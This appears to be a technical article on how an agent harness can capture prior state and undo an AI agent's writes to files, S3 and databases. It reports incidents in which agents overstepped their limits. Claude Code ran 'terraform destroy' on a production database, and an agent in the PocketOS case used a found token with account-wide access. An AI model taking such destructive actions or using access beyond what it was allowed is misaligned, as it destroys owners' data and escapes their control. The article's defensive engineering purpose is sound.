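Each update stores the complete old row, even if it changes only one column. With 500-byte rows, 200 corrections add 100 KB, while 200 versions of the 2 GB file in S3 take up 400 GB. SQL Server keeps this history indefinitely unless the owner sets a limit.

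It is easy to query the wrong time, because SQL Server records these times in UTC. A user in Berlin who enters 10:04 local time in winter gets the state at 11:04, after the agent's change, and may conclude that the quantity was always 50. It is also easy to overlook a table, because each one needs its own versioning. If a trigger marks the product "low stock" in a second table without versioning, the history won't contain the mark's old value.

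#### Point-in-time recovery

The PostgreSQL database can return to a past moment by combining a full backup with its log of later changes. To recover the state at 10:04, an administrator copies last night's backup to a second server and has PostgreSQL replay the log up to that time. This works as long as the owner keeps a backup from before the mistake and an unbroken log of changes since that backup.

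The log takes up little space for small changes, and most of the space goes to the full backups. By default, PostgreSQL logs a whole 8 KB page the first time it changes after a checkpoint (when the database has written its changes from memory to disk), so 200 scattered corrections add roughly 1.6 MB, or somewhat more if they also change indexes.

PostgreSQL can't replay the log for just one row or table. The administrator has to restore a copy of the whole database, look up the 100 there and write it into the live database. Switching customers over to the restored copy would be quicker, but it would discard every sale since 10:04.

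#### Neon and Dolt

Neon, a hosted version of PostgreSQL, makes this second copy almost immediately. Its storage keeps old page versions along with the log, so it can open a branch (a separate, writable view of the database) as of a past moment. The branch shares all unchanged data with the original instead of copying it. A user can open a branch as of 10:04, read the 100 and write it to the live database, as long as 10:04 is still within the restore window. The length of that window depends on the customer's plan.

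Dolt lets users commit, branch and merge table rows as programmers do with files in Git. It stores each table as a tree of small chunks, and versions share all the chunks that haven't changed, so 200 commits with one correction each would probably take up a few megabytes. Users can query a table as of any earlier commit, however old, and restore one row from it.

But Dolt's history contains only Dolt commits, and by default an ordinary SQL transaction saves its changes without creating one. If a user enters the 100 and the agent overwrites it before anyone makes a Dolt commit, the history doesn't include the 100. A harness should therefore make a Dolt commit before each of the agent's writes, or turn on the setting that makes one for every transaction.

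| Method | What versions share | How long history lasts | Restoring one row |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 versioning | Nothing | Until an expiry rule or a user deletes it | Extract it from the old file |
| System-versioned table | Unchanged rows | No limit by default in SQL Server | One query and one update |
| Point-in-time recovery | Everything since the last full backup except the logged changes | As long as the backup and log survive | Restore a second server, then copy the row |
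| Neon | Unchanged data | The plan's restore window | Open a branch, then copy the row |
| Dolt | Unchanged chunks | No limit | One query and one update |

### Versions of separate objects

The database methods can show several rows as they were at one moment, but S3 versions each object separately, so no version identifier covers two objects. Suppose an agent uploads a new stock.csv at 10:00:01 and a matching totals.csv at 10:00:04. To undo the step, the harness needs a record that these two versions belong together, so it should store both identifiers under one action.

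Without such a record, a user can go by time. AWS publishes a sample program, the Rollback Tool for Amazon S3, which returns a bucket or a folder to how it was at a given second. It compares an inventory of the bucket with that time and prepares jobs that add or remove delete markers and copy old versions forward. The user can review the jobs before running them. If the user picks 10:00:02 in this example, the new stock.csv ends up next to the old totals.csv. The tool also reverses whatever colleagues have uploaded to the same folder since then. (Putting several resources back together raises other difficulties, even when every version is available.)

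According to AWS, the tool can reverse ten million changes in under an hour, but it needs the inventory first. It can start within 15 minutes if a live inventory is already on, while the ordinary inventory can add up to 48 hours. For a large bucket, turning on the live inventory beforehand therefore matters more than the tool's speed.

### When the agent can delete the history

In February 2026, an agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a site for online courses, along with its automated snapshots. The site's operator, alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, gives a detailed first-hand account. The operator managed the site with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a state file. The loss happened in stages:

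1. The operator had moved to a new computer without the state file, so Terraform assumed that nothing existed and began creating duplicates.
2. The operator stopped it and asked Claude Code to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile, the operator copied over an archive from the old computer. Claude Code unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real site.
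4. Claude Code ran "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file.

The database held two and a half years of homework and projects, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. Daily backups had been running, but the request to delete the database also covered its snapshots. AWS support found a snapshot that the customer couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The operator had upgraded to a support plan with faster responses, which adds about 10% to the bill.

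Afterwards, the operator set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage, including copies in a versioned S3 bucket. A nightly job now builds a fresh database from the latest backup and runs a query on it to check that the backup works. The operator also switched on deletion protection, but acknowledges that someone can still turn it off from the command line.

Whether a deletion can be undone can also depend on how the agent makes it. On 13 April 2026, a Railway customer lost a database volume through a request to Railway's API. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee explains that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Agents usually work through the API, so they had less protection than a person using the dashboard. After the PocketOS incident later that month, Railway extended the window to API deletions and also delayed the deletion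 of backups, according to Abdelwahab. The token in that incident gave access to the customer's entire account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project.

#### Separate permissions

An agent can do ordinary work in S3 with permission to read, upload and make simple deletions, which only add markers. AWS recommends denying three other permissions to anyone who doesn't need them:

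- DeleteObjectVersion, which allows permanent deletion of a version.
- PutBucketVersioning, which allows a user to suspend versioning.
- PutLifecycleConfiguration, which allows a user to set an expiry rule, for example one that deletes old versions after a day.

The last of these is easy to overlook because changing a rule deletes nothing at first. Bucket owners can also require a second form of authentication for permanent deletions and changes to versioning. These protections don't help if the agent can find an administrator's key on the same machine, as the agent in the PocketOS case found a token.

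#### Retention locks

A retention lock protects a version even from people who could normally delete it. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock, and the web console does so automatically for anyone who has it. In compliance mode, not even the account's root user can delete the version or shorten the lock, and the only way to remove the data early is to close the AWS account. In either mode, an agent can still upload a new version or add a delete marker.

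A fixed-length lock can expire before the prior version is needed. If a bucket locks every version for 30 days, S3 counts those days from when the version was uploaded. A file uploaded in January is no longer locked when an agent overwrites it in June, and an agent with sufficient rights could delete the old version the same day.

S3's variable retention suits undo better because it keeps a version locked while a hold is on and starts the countdown only when someone releases the hold. A service separate from the agent could release the hold when a new version arrives, so that the January file stays locked for 30 days after the June overwrite. If the service fails to release the hold, the old version stays locked and the charges continue.

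Compliance mode also prevents people from deleting unwanted data. If an agent stuck in a loop uploads a 5 GB file 500 times in one night under a 90-day lock, the owner pays about $57.50 a month for three months, or $172.50 in total. If one of the uploads contains a customer's medical record by mistake, nobody can delete it until the lock expires. Locking only a separate bucket of chosen backups, and keeping personal data out of it where possible, avoids most of this risk.

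## What if the state changes between the capture and the write?

S3 versioning and system-versioned tables save the exact value a write replaces, because the storage system makes the copy as part of the write. A harness that reads the record itself and then sends the write leaves a gap between the two steps. Suppose a shop sells three units during that gap.

| Step | Quantity in the database | Saved before-image |
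|---|---|---|
| The harness reads the record and saves the 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The shop sells three units | 97 | 100 |
| The agent writes 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A user undoes the agent's write | 100 | 100 |

After the undo, the database lists three units that customers have already taken home. No step produces an error, and 100 looks plausible because it was correct a moment before the write. The mistake may therefore last until the next stock count.

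The agent's write also erased the effect of the sale. The HTTP specification edited by Fielding describes this as the "lost update" problem, in which one client accidentally overwrites another's change. A user could have repaired the lost update if the harness had saved 97, but the before-image is 100, so the undo makes the loss permanent.

### How likely is a write in the gap?

If other writes arrive at random at an average rate *r*, the chance that none arrives during a gap of length *t* is e^(−*rt*). The chance of at least one is therefore

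1 − e^(−*rt*)

Here is what that gives for a record that other people change once a minute on average.

| Gap between capture and write | Possible cause | Chance of a stale before-image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | The harness reads just before it writes | 0.17% |
| 30 seconds | The model plans the change after reading | 39% |
| 5 minutes | The user takes a while to approve the write | 99% |

Small chances add up over a long job. With a 0.1-second gap, 200 writes have a 28% chance of leaving at least one stale before-image. With a 30-second gap, about 79 of the 200 before-images would be stale.

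The rate has to include changes to anything in the before-image. If 1,000 products each sell once an hour, a single product's record has a 0.003% chance of changing during a gap of 0.1 seconds. If the before-image is a copy of the whole database file, the chance is 2.7%, because any sale changes the file. Sales also bunch together, so the estimate for a job that runs at lunchtime should use the lunchtime rate.

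Given these numbers, an agent should reuse what it read while planning only if the write itself can check that nothing has changed since then, even though reuse saves a request.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for such gaps in 66 agent tasks involving email, banking, travel and Slack. They named the collection TOCTOU-Bench, after "time of check to time of use", the security term for acting on a state that may have changed since a program checked it. In 56 of the tasks, one step read something and a later step assumed it hadn't changed. Races are possible in those tasks, but the researchers didn't measure how often they occur.

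Combining two tool calls into one shortened the average gap in the Slack tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer had to reply between them. At one outside write a minute, this would reduce the chance of a race from 2.8% to 0.12%.

The combined calls, rewritten prompts and an automatic monitor together reduced the share of runs containing a vulnerability from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The 12% is oddly low, since the researchers had found by hand that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. Their monitor detected only 14% of vulnerable plans, or about eight of the 55, so the 12% probably counts only what the monitor caught. This makes the shorter gap a more convincing result than the drop from 12% to 8%.

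Waiting for a user's approval can create the longest gap between the capture and the write. According to finisky's *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, Claude Code compares a file's modification time and content with what it last read, once before it asks for approval and again just before it writes. A code comment prohibits asynchronous operations between the last check and the write. Leaving them out keeps Claude Code's own background tasks from running in that interval, but a separate program could still save the file then.

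### Three orderings in ScyllaDB

ScyllaDB has the same gap between its extra read and the write, and its documentation describes three ways two concurrent writes can interleave. The examples below use the stock record, where the quantity starts at 100, the sale writes 97, and the agent writes 50 with a later timestamp.

| Order in which the steps run | Before-image of the sale | Before-image of the agent's write |
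|---|---|---|
| Sale reads, sale writes, agent reads, agent writes | 100 | 97 |
| Both read, then both write | 100 | 100 |
| Agent reads, agent writes, sale reads, sale writes | 50 | 100 |

The final quantity is 50 in all three cases, because ScyllaDB keeps the value with the latest timestamp, even if a write with an earlier timestamp arrives after it. Only the top row has correct before-images. In the middle row, the agent's before-image is stale, as in the example with the harness.

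In the bottom row, the log lists the sale before the agent's write because the sale has the earlier timestamp, but the sale's before-image is 50, the value written in the agent's later entry. Someone who used that before-image to cancel the sale would set the quantity to 50.

ScyllaDB warns that such anomalies will be "the common case" when clients write to the same row and column concurrently with timestamps from different sources. It advises users to avoid such writes, for example by assigning each partition key to a single process. The shop would then have to send its sales and the agent's corrections for a product through the same process, which is practical only if the shop controls both programs.

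A harness may be able to repair some of these before-images from the log, since ScyllaDB also records the new value of every write. In all three cases, the entry before the agent's is the sale, with a new value of 97, and the agent's write replaced that value in timestamp order. If a before-image differs from the new value in the previous entry for that column, the harness can suspect a race and use the value from that entry instead. This works only for columns that each write replaces completely, and only while the earlier entry is still in the log.

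### Locks and transactions

A lock closes the gap by making other writers wait. In PostgreSQL, the harness can lock the row as it reads it:

```
BEGIN;
SELECT quantity FROM stock WHERE id = 15 FOR UPDATE;
-- the harness saves the result here
UPDATE stock SET quantity = 50 WHERE id = 15;
COMMIT;
```

If the sale comes first, the SELECT returns 97. If the sale comes later, it waits until the agent's transaction has finished. Either way, the harness saves the value that its write replaces.

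FOR UPDATE is essential because putting BEGIN and COMMIT around the read and the write isn't enough at PostgreSQL's default isolation level. Without FOR UPDATE, the transaction can read 100 and then, after the sale commits 97, overwrite the 97 without an error.

The strictest isolation level, SERIALIZABLE, also works without the explicit lock. If the row has changed since the transaction read it, PostgreSQL cancels the transaction with an error. The harness then has to start again from the read, which now returns 97, and replace the before-image from the failed attempt.

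#### How long to hold a lock

Holding locks while the model thinks can cause deadlocks and leave little benefit from running agents in parallel. Lyu and colleagues ran groups of agents on ten workloads that made them compete for the same state. Under one classical method, each agent locks whatever it reads or writes and keeps the locks until it finishes. This caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and the agents finished only 1.04 times as fast as they would have one after another. In a deadlock, agents wait for each other's locks and none can proceed. Agents tend to read widely, for example by searching a whole repository, so they lock far more than they change.

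Letting agents work freely and checking for conflicts at the end did no better. The system cancelled and restarted work 0.95 times per trial. Compared with agents working in turn, these agents ran at 0.93 times the speed and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

To save a correct before-image, the harness only needs to hold the lock from the read to the write. It can wait until the model has issued the call, then lock the record, save the old value, write the new one and release the lock. If this takes 20 milliseconds, it will hardly delay other writers.

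A short lock protects the undo but not the agent's decision. If the agent chose 50 because it had read 100 and concluded that half the stock was missing, 50 may still be wrong even if the before-image of 97 is correct. CoAgent, middleware built by Lyu and colleagues, notifies an agent when another agent changes something it has read, and lets the model judge whether its plan still holds. This made the ten workloads 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn, and correctness stayed within 5%. In 5% of trials with an inexpensive model, agents misjudged whether a notification mattered.

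*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) compares locking before an agent reads with checking for conflicts when it commits. In a workload where one agent edits and another reviews, both methods dropped the reviewer's change in every session, after the model had done the work. The check at commit also missed some stale reads. In three runs, an agent read the first version of a ticket and passed it on while a colleague was preparing a second version. The reading agent wrote nothing, so the system never checked its read.

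### Conditional writes

A conditional write needs no lock, because the server checks for changes at the moment of writing. If the stock record is in a web service that supports HTTP's version tokens, called ETags, it works like this:

1. The harness requests the record and receives a quantity of 100 with the token "v7".
2. It saves both.
3. It sends the new quantity of 50 with the header If-Match: "v7".
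4. The server compares "v7" with the record's current token. If they match, it writes the 50 in the same step.
5. If a sale has changed the token to "v8", the server rejects the write with status 412, "Precondition Failed".

If the write succeeds, the value it replaced was 100, no matter how long ago the harness read it. The read from the agent's planning can therefore serve as a before-image, as long as the harness kept the token. With a gap of 30 seconds and one sale a minute, 61% of writes would succeed without another read. For the rest, the harness would need to read the value again and retry. A retry within 0.1 seconds of the new read will almost always succeed.

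A strong ETag changes whenever the visible content does, but some servers issue weak ETags, which can stay the same through changes the server treats as minor. Nottingham, replying to a developer who wanted to use ETags this way, explains that the server must compare even weak tags as if they were strong. If a server ignores this rule, a successful write doesn't prove that the before-image is exact.

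S3 also accepts If-Match. A versioned bucket keeps the replaced version even without this condition, but the condition also stops the agent from overwriting a colleague's upload. In an unversioned bucket, it confirms that the harness's saved copy matches the object being replaced. The table lists the responses given in AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* and what a harness could do about each.

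| Response | Meaning | Next step for the harness |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The ETag matched | Keep the before-image |
| 412 | Somebody has changed the object | Save the new version and reconsider the write |
| 409 | The request conflicted with another one | Read the object again and retry |
| 404 | Somebody has deleted the object | Record that it doesn't exist and reconsider the write |

AWS recommends uploading the object again after a 404. An agent's harness should probably ask the user first, since the upload would bring back a file that a colleague may have deleted on purpose. If the user agrees, undoing the upload means deleting the file, because the upload no longer replaces anything.

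When uploading an object that should be new, the harness can send `If-None-Match: *`. S3 then accepts the upload only if no current object has that name, so the harness can safely record that there was no earlier value. Since September 2025, S3 has also supported conditional deletes, which succeed only if the ETag in the request still matches the object's, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports conditional deletes in S3 general purpose buckets* (2025).

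Many remote services offer no version token. If a service or database accepts conditions on the data itself, the old value can take the token's place:

```
UPDATE stock SET quantity = 50
WHERE id = 15 AND quantity = 100;
```

If the sale comes first, this statement changes no rows, and the harness knows that its before-image is stale.

#### Values that change and change back

Suppose the shop sells three units and the customer returns them a minute later. The quantity goes from 100 to 97 and back to 100. A version counter would advance twice, so a write conditional on it would fail. A write conditional on the quantity would succeed, and so might one conditional on an ETag computed from the content.

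Letting the write through is usually harmless for undo, because the write does replace a quantity of 100. It causes a problem if the harness has saved more fields than the condition checks. If a colleague raises the product's price from $20 to $25 between the capture and the write, the condition "quantity = 100" still holds, but a before-image of the whole record contains the old price. Restoring it would also undo the colleague's change. The condition should therefore cover every field that the undo will write back.

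A counter also helps after a lost connection. Suppose the harness sends the 50, receives no response, and then reads 100. The write may never have arrived, or a colleague may have already changed the 50 back to 100. The value is the same in both cases, but the counter is different. If it is still at 7, the write hasn't taken effect, and if it is at 9, two writes have.

### Writes that return the old value

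In PostgreSQL 18, the reply to an update can include the value that the update replaced:

```
UPDATE stock SET quantity = 50 WHERE id = 15
RETURNING old.quantity, new.quantity;
```

If the sale has reduced the quantity to 97, the reply contains 97 and 50. If one statement changes many rows, the reply includes the old values of all of them. PostgreSQL's *Returning Data from Modified Rows* recommends the feature especially when the modified rows would otherwise be hard to identify reliably. A bulk deletion in PostgreSQL can return every row it removes, whereas ScyllaDB saves no before-images for range deletes.

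The reply also helps the harness undo commands that either insert a row or update an existing one. The old values are normally empty if the row is new, so the harness can tell whether to delete the row or restore it. The harness should check the old primary key, because an ordinary column can be empty in an existing row too. The reply covers only the table the statement names, so if a trigger sets the "low stock" mark in another table, the harness has to capture that mark separately.

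The old value arrives only after the database has carried out the write, which seems to break the rule of saving first. PostgreSQL offers a way round this, because a change isn't final until the transaction commits:

1. The harness begins a transaction and sends the update.
2. PostgreSQL returns the 97.
3. The harness saves the 97 to storage that survives a crash.
4. The harness commits.

If the harness crashes before the last step, PostgreSQL cancels the update and the quantity stays at 97. The row stays locked while the harness saves the old value, so the save should be quick.

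DynamoDB, a database service from AWS, can also return old values. AWS's *returnValues* describes options to return either the whole item as it was before an update or only the old values of the changed fields. For operations that replace a whole item, AWS says the returned values use no read capacity and are strongly consistent, meaning that they include all earlier completed writes, so the before-image is exact.

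But a single DynamoDB update is final as soon as it succeeds, so a crash can still lose the reply. This wouldn't satisfy Waghmare and Sufi, whose scheme requires a confirmed copy before the call. A harness can combine a saved copy with a condition instead, since AWS's *update-item* allows an update to depend on a field's expected value:

1. The harness reads the 100 and saves it.
2. It asks DynamoDB to set the quantity to 50 if it is still 100.
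3. The sale has changed it to 97, so DynamoDB rejects the update and returns the current item with the error.
4. The harness saves the 97 and tries again with 97 as the condition.

Since June 2023, DynamoDB has had an option to include in the error a copy of the item as it was during the failed attempt, at no additional cost (AWS, *Amazon DynamoDB now simplifies and lowers the cost*, 2023). With this option, the second attempt can use that copy instead of a new read.

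### Writers that ignore the lock

PostgreSQL enforces its row locks, so a sale has to wait even if the shop's software predates the agent. A lock that the harness keeps in a file or a separate service is only a convention, so software that doesn't check for it will write 97 as usual. Most file locks on Linux work the same way, and a shell command such as "sed -i" doesn't check for them.

CoAgent has the same limit, since a colleague who bypasses it can still cause a stale before-image.

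A lock in a separate service needs an expiry time, or a crashed harness could block other programs forever. But if the harness only stalls after saving the prior value of 100, the lock may expire before the harness writes. Another program can then take the lock and write 97, and when the harness resumes, it overwrites the 97 as if it still held the lock.

A conditional write is more reliable because the other programs don't have to cooperate. If the shop's software writes 97 without any condition, the record's token still changes, and the agent's write fails as it should. But the condition can't protect the agent's write afterwards. If the shop's software read 100 before the agent wrote 50, it can still write 97 over the 50 without detecting the change.

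The owner of an S3 bucket can use a bucket policy to require a condition on every upload, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports enforcement of conditional write operations* (2024). A similar policy can cover deletions. Older programs that send no condition will then fail, so the owner has to update them first.

### Testing the guards

A version token changes whenever anything in the record changes, even if the change is irrelevant to the agent's task. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this blocks safe work. Its test system, ShiftGuard, has 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting a role.

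One operation promotes a data snapshot, meaning that it releases the snapshot for use. The agent sees that the snapshot has passed validation and is at version 17. Before the promotion goes through, another program makes one of three changes:

- The validation fails, and the version becomes 18. Promotion is now unsafe.
- An audit field changes, and the version becomes 18. Promotion is still safe.
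- A note appears in a separate table, and the version stays at 17. Promotion is still safe.

A version guard blocks the write if the version has changed. A predicate guard checks the facts that make the operation safe. In this case, it checks that the snapshot has passed validation, that nobody has promoted it yet, and that policy allows the promotion. Both guards run inside the same SQL statement as the write. The researchers compared them with other methods on PostgreSQL, using scripted actions and forcing the competing change to happen between the check and the write. They tested each method on 3,520 decisions.

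| Method | Unsafe writes, of all decisions | Harmless changes blocked | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without a check | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Version guard, token held by the harness | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Transaction with a row lock | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |
| SERIALIZABLE transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |

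The 45.5% figure follows from the test design. Each operation ran under 11 conditions, five with a harmful change, five with a harmless one, and one with no change. A separate check failed in all five harmful conditions, or 45.5% of the 11, so it was no better than no check. The 80% figure also follows from the design, because four of the five harmless changes advanced the version. In a real system, both figures depend on what other people are changing and when.

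In tests where competing writes arrived at random, a separate check led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, because the gap between the check and the write was so short. Without any check, as many as 66% were unsafe with 16 competing writers and 0.3 seconds for the agent to think. A quick check just before writing is therefore worth having when nothing better is available, though it can't guarantee that the write is safe.

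The differences in speed hardly matter for an agent, because even at 0.68 milliseconds each, 200 guarded writes take 0.14 seconds. However, the database ran on the same machine, and a SERIALIZABLE transaction that has to retry over a slow network would take noticeably longer.

#### Tokens from the model

A version guard is less reliable if the model supplies the version. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small open models and replayed them with the version each model had written into its proposal. An unsafe write got through in 4.9% of decisions, compared with none when the harness used the version it had recorded itself.

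Unsafe writes got through because models miscopied the version number. If the agent has seen version 17 but puts 18 in its proposal, and a harmful change then advances the record to 18, the check passes. Phi-4-mini gave a wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals and let through unsafe writes in 14.7% of decisions. Larger models copied better, and Gemma4-31B's rate was 0.1%. The harness already has the right version number from its own read, so there is no reason to rely on the model's copy.

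#### What a predicate leaves out

A predicate guard protects only against the dangers its author thought of. The researchers added five that the predicates didn't cover, such as a new reference to a file the agent was about to delete, and the predicate guard caught none of them. The version guard caught the three that changed the record itself but missed the two in other tables.

Adding a reference check to the deletion statement helped only if the reference already existed when the statement began. If another program was adding one at that moment, the deletion still went ahead in all 100 trials. Having both programs lock the file's record first fixed this and raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. Again, the fix works only if every program that adds references takes the lock.

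#### After a blocked write

A blocked agent may retry the write, and the wording of the error affects how often it does. In 1,839 cases where no retry could be safe, agents retried 48.2% of the time when the error reported only a version change and included a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate was 26.6% when the error included the current data, 5.2% when it also reported that a precondition had failed, and 1.6% when it named the precondition. These were also small models, and the guard would have stopped the retries anyway, but a clear error reduces wasted calls.

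### A safe write with a stale before-image

Zheng and colleagues tested whether writes were safe, but not whether they could be undone. The predicate guard tolerates harmless changes, which can make an undo restore the wrong value. Suppose the guard allows a stock correction as long as the product is active and no stocktaking is in progress. The harness saves a quantity of 100, the sale reduces it to 97, and the agent writes 50. The guard correctly allows the write because both conditions still hold, but the before-image is three units too high. A version guard would have blocked the write and shown that the saved copy was out of date.

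It follows that a harness with a predicate guard has to capture the old value in the same atomic step as the write. PostgreSQL 18 can do both in one statement:

```
BEGIN;
UPDATE stock SET quantity = 50
WHERE id = 15 AND active AND NOT stocktaking
RETURNING old.quantity;
-- the harness saves the 97 here
COMMIT;
```

Where the service can't return old values, the harness can use a version guard and retry after harmless changes. When the service rejects a write, the harness rereads the record, saves the current value, 97, and checks that the product is still active with no stocktaking in progress. If so, it retries with the new token. ShiftGuard's version guard didn't retry, which is partly why it blocked so much safe work. With a retry, most harmless changes would add one read and one write, and the before-image would match what the agent replaced.

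## What can go wrong when saved state is put back?

A set of before-images can be wrong even when each one is exact, if the harness captured them at different moments. Suppose a company has 100 units of a product in one warehouse and 20 in another, and a colleague moves 30 from the first to the second. The harness saves the first record just before the move and the second just after it, so the saved quantities are 100 and 50. Both were correct when the harness read them, but restoring both records would give a total of 150 units when the company has only 120.

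A consistent set can do harm too, because restoring it may erase work that people did after the capture.

### Copying a live SQLite database

SQLite's rollback mode saves old pages in a journal. According to SQLite's documentation, its write-ahead mode instead leaves them in the database file, here stock.db, and appends the new pages to a log, stock.db-wal. By default, SQLite moves the changes into stock.db only when the log reaches 1,000 pages (about 4 MB) or when the last program using the database closes it.

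Suppose a sale has reduced the quantity from 100 to 97, but the new page is still in the log. A harness that copies only stock.db saves the old quantity, 100, even if nobody writes anything during the copy. If each sale adds three pages to the log, the copy can miss more than 300 sales.

The copy can also be corrupt. In *How exactly does corruption happen during WAL checkpoint?*, esiy (2024) asked about the worst that could happen when a backup tool copies the files of a running database one after the other. Dan Kennedy, an SQLite developer, replied that this could damage the tree of pages SQLite uses to find rows. When SQLite moves changes from the log into stock.db, it skips any page that has a newer version in the log, even if it can't move that version yet because another program is still reading an older state. The database file may then contain a page from after a change and its parent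 page from before it. SQLite can handle this as long as it has the log, but without it, some rows may have no page leading to them.

Another participant in the thread, Simon Slavin, expected SQLite to find an uncorrupted combination even if the two files came from different times. Spence, a developer, had been copying only the .db file of a website's database. He found that all seven daily backups were corrupt, and he blames the copying method.

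SQLite's documentation lists three safe ways to copy a live database: the VACUUM INTO command, a programming interface for backups, and the sqlite3_rsync utility. Harnesses that rely on Git use none of these. Git reads files one at a time, so a shadow repository can save stock.db and its log as they were at different moments.

Restoring a database file can corrupt the data. If the harness restores an old stock.db and leaves the current log beside it, SQLite may combine pages that don't belong together. If the harness deletes stock.db and creates a new file while the shop's software has the old one open, the two files share one log name, and recovering one may use pages from the other. A harness should therefore have every program close the database before it restores anything. SQLite also warns against carrying an open connection across a fork, the call *DeltaBox* uses to save a process's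 memory, so an agent's process should probably close its databases before that kind of checkpoint too.

### Crash-consistent and application-consistent snapshots

A snapshot that captures both SQLite files at the same instant avoids the mismatch. It is crash-consistent, meaning it holds what was on the disk at one moment, as if the power had failed. SQLite can recover from that as usual by reading its log. Stronger kinds of snapshot need some cooperation from the software that is writing. Microsoft's *An overview of Azure VM backup* distinguishes three levels of consistency for virtual machines.

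| Snapshot | What it contains | What happens after a restore |
|---|---|---|
| Crash-consistent | Data that had reached the disk | The machine checks its disk, and programs verify and repair their own data |
| File-system-consistent | All files at the same moment | The machine starts normally, but programs may have to repair their own data |
| Application-consistent | Also data in memory and unfinished writes | Programs start in a consistent state |

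PostgreSQL's *File System Level Backup* explains how a database deals with the weakest of these. An administrator can take a snapshot while the server is running. A server started from that snapshot recovers as it would after a crash, by replaying its log. Copying a running server's files with an ordinary program such as tar isn't good enough, even if the administrator disallows all connections first, because tar doesn't read the files at one instant and the server keeps some data in memory.

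The snapshot has to include the log. If the data and the log are on separate disks, the snapshots of both have to be simultaneous, which some systems can't guarantee. In that case, the PostgreSQL documentation recommends stopping the server long enough to take all the snapshots, or using PostgreSQL's own backup method, which tolerates changes during the copy. Amazon's cloud disks support simultaneous snapshots, according to AWS's *Taking crash-consistent snapshots across multiple Amazon EBS volumes*.

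Crash consistency is of little use to a program that keeps no log. Suppose a script writes a stock report in two halves, and the snapshot is taken between them. After a restore, the report has only its first half, and nothing on the disk can complete it. AWS's *Create Amazon EBS snapshots* notes that a disk snapshot also leaves out data that applications or the operating system have cached in memory, and recommends pausing writes before taking one.

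Pausing helps at two levels, the filesystem and the program. On Linux, fsfreeze lets current filesystem operations finish and blocks new ones until the snapshot is done. This leaves the filesystem in order, but the freeze can still fall between the two halves of the report, because each half is a separate operation. To prevent that, the program has to reach a good stopping point before the snapshot. On Windows, a system service coordinates this with programs that support it. On Linux, the machine's owner has to write scripts that prepare each program. Microsoft labels the backup application-consistent if the scripts succeed, so the label is reliable only if the scripts prepare the programs properly.

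Waiting for programs to stop takes time, which is why Microsoft suggests crash-consistent backups for workloads that are sensitive to delay. This is easier to handle in an agent's harness than in a backup service, because the agent's own commands usually stop between tool calls. The harness only has to handle processes the agent has left running in the background, such as a development server.

### Planarian's combined snapshots

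Even a perfect snapshot of a machine leaves out the remote services the agent has changed. *Planarian* describes an agent that cleans up records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If the user restores only the local files, the report goes back to the old stock quantity of 100, while the database keeps the new quantity of 50.

Planarian deals with this by saving both sides together. It runs the agent's commands in a sandbox and sends its database requests through a proxy. A snapshot then goes as follows:

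1. Planarian takes an exclusive lock. It waits for current commands and requests to finish and holds back new ones.
2. It freezes all processes in the sandbox.
3. It saves their memory with CRIU, a Linux tool for checkpointing processes, and takes a ZFS snapshot of the files.
4. It records how many requests the agent has sent to the database so far.
5. If every part has succeeded, it marks the snapshot as valid. Then it unfreezes the processes.

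The database doesn't need to support snapshots, because the proxy makes each change reversible when the agent requests it. The proxy turns one SQL statement into three and runs them as one transaction. In simplified form, the stock correction becomes:

```
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO before_images SELECT * FROM stock WHERE id = 15;
UPDATE stock SET quantity = 50 WHERE id = 15;
INSERT INTO after_images SELECT id FROM stock WHERE id = 15;
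COMMIT;
```

The database keeps all three changes or none of them, so a crash can't leave a new quantity without its before-image. The after-image contains only the keys of the affected rows. Planarian uses these keys to delete rows that the agent added, and the before-images to restore rows that the agent modified or deleted. The proxy rejects any request it can't make reversible.

The proxy also uses a lock to handle requests one at a time, so that its undo log records them in the right order. Suppose the agent changes the quantity from 100 to 50 and then to 40. The two before-images are 100 and 50. Undoing the latest change first restores the quantity to 50 and then to 100, which is correct, but the opposite order would leave it at 50.

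To roll back, Planarian stops the sandbox, undoes the database changes made since the snapshot, restores the files, and restores the processes last. If the processes started earlier, they could read or change files that Planarian was still restoring.

#### What the experiments measured

Planarian did better than full snapshots in the terminal tasks (1% against 20%) and the DevOps tasks (under 3% against 59%). Part of the difference comes from its use of ZFS, since the full snapshots ran on ext4, and part comes from saving only the memory that had changed.

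After a restore, Linux marks all of a process's memory as changed, so CRIU's next incremental checkpoint would normally save everything again. Planarian clears those marks before the process resumes, which made the first snapshot after a rollback 11 times as fast with 8 GB of memory in use. Rolling back 8 GB of files was 67 times as fast as with full snapshots, but rolling back 8 GB of memory was only four times as fast, because Planarian still had to rebuild the process.

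The researchers tested the combined snapshots on 50 database tasks, again by replaying an agent's requests. Planarian took a snapshot after each request and rolled back both the sandbox and the database, which added 3% to the total time. The extra SQL made database requests take 1.3 times as long, but they were so short that this accounted for less than 0.3% of the total time. The rest of the 3% came from rollbacks and from snapshots that didn't finish while the model was thinking, since the agent sometimes sent several requests in a row.

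#### When somebody else uses the database

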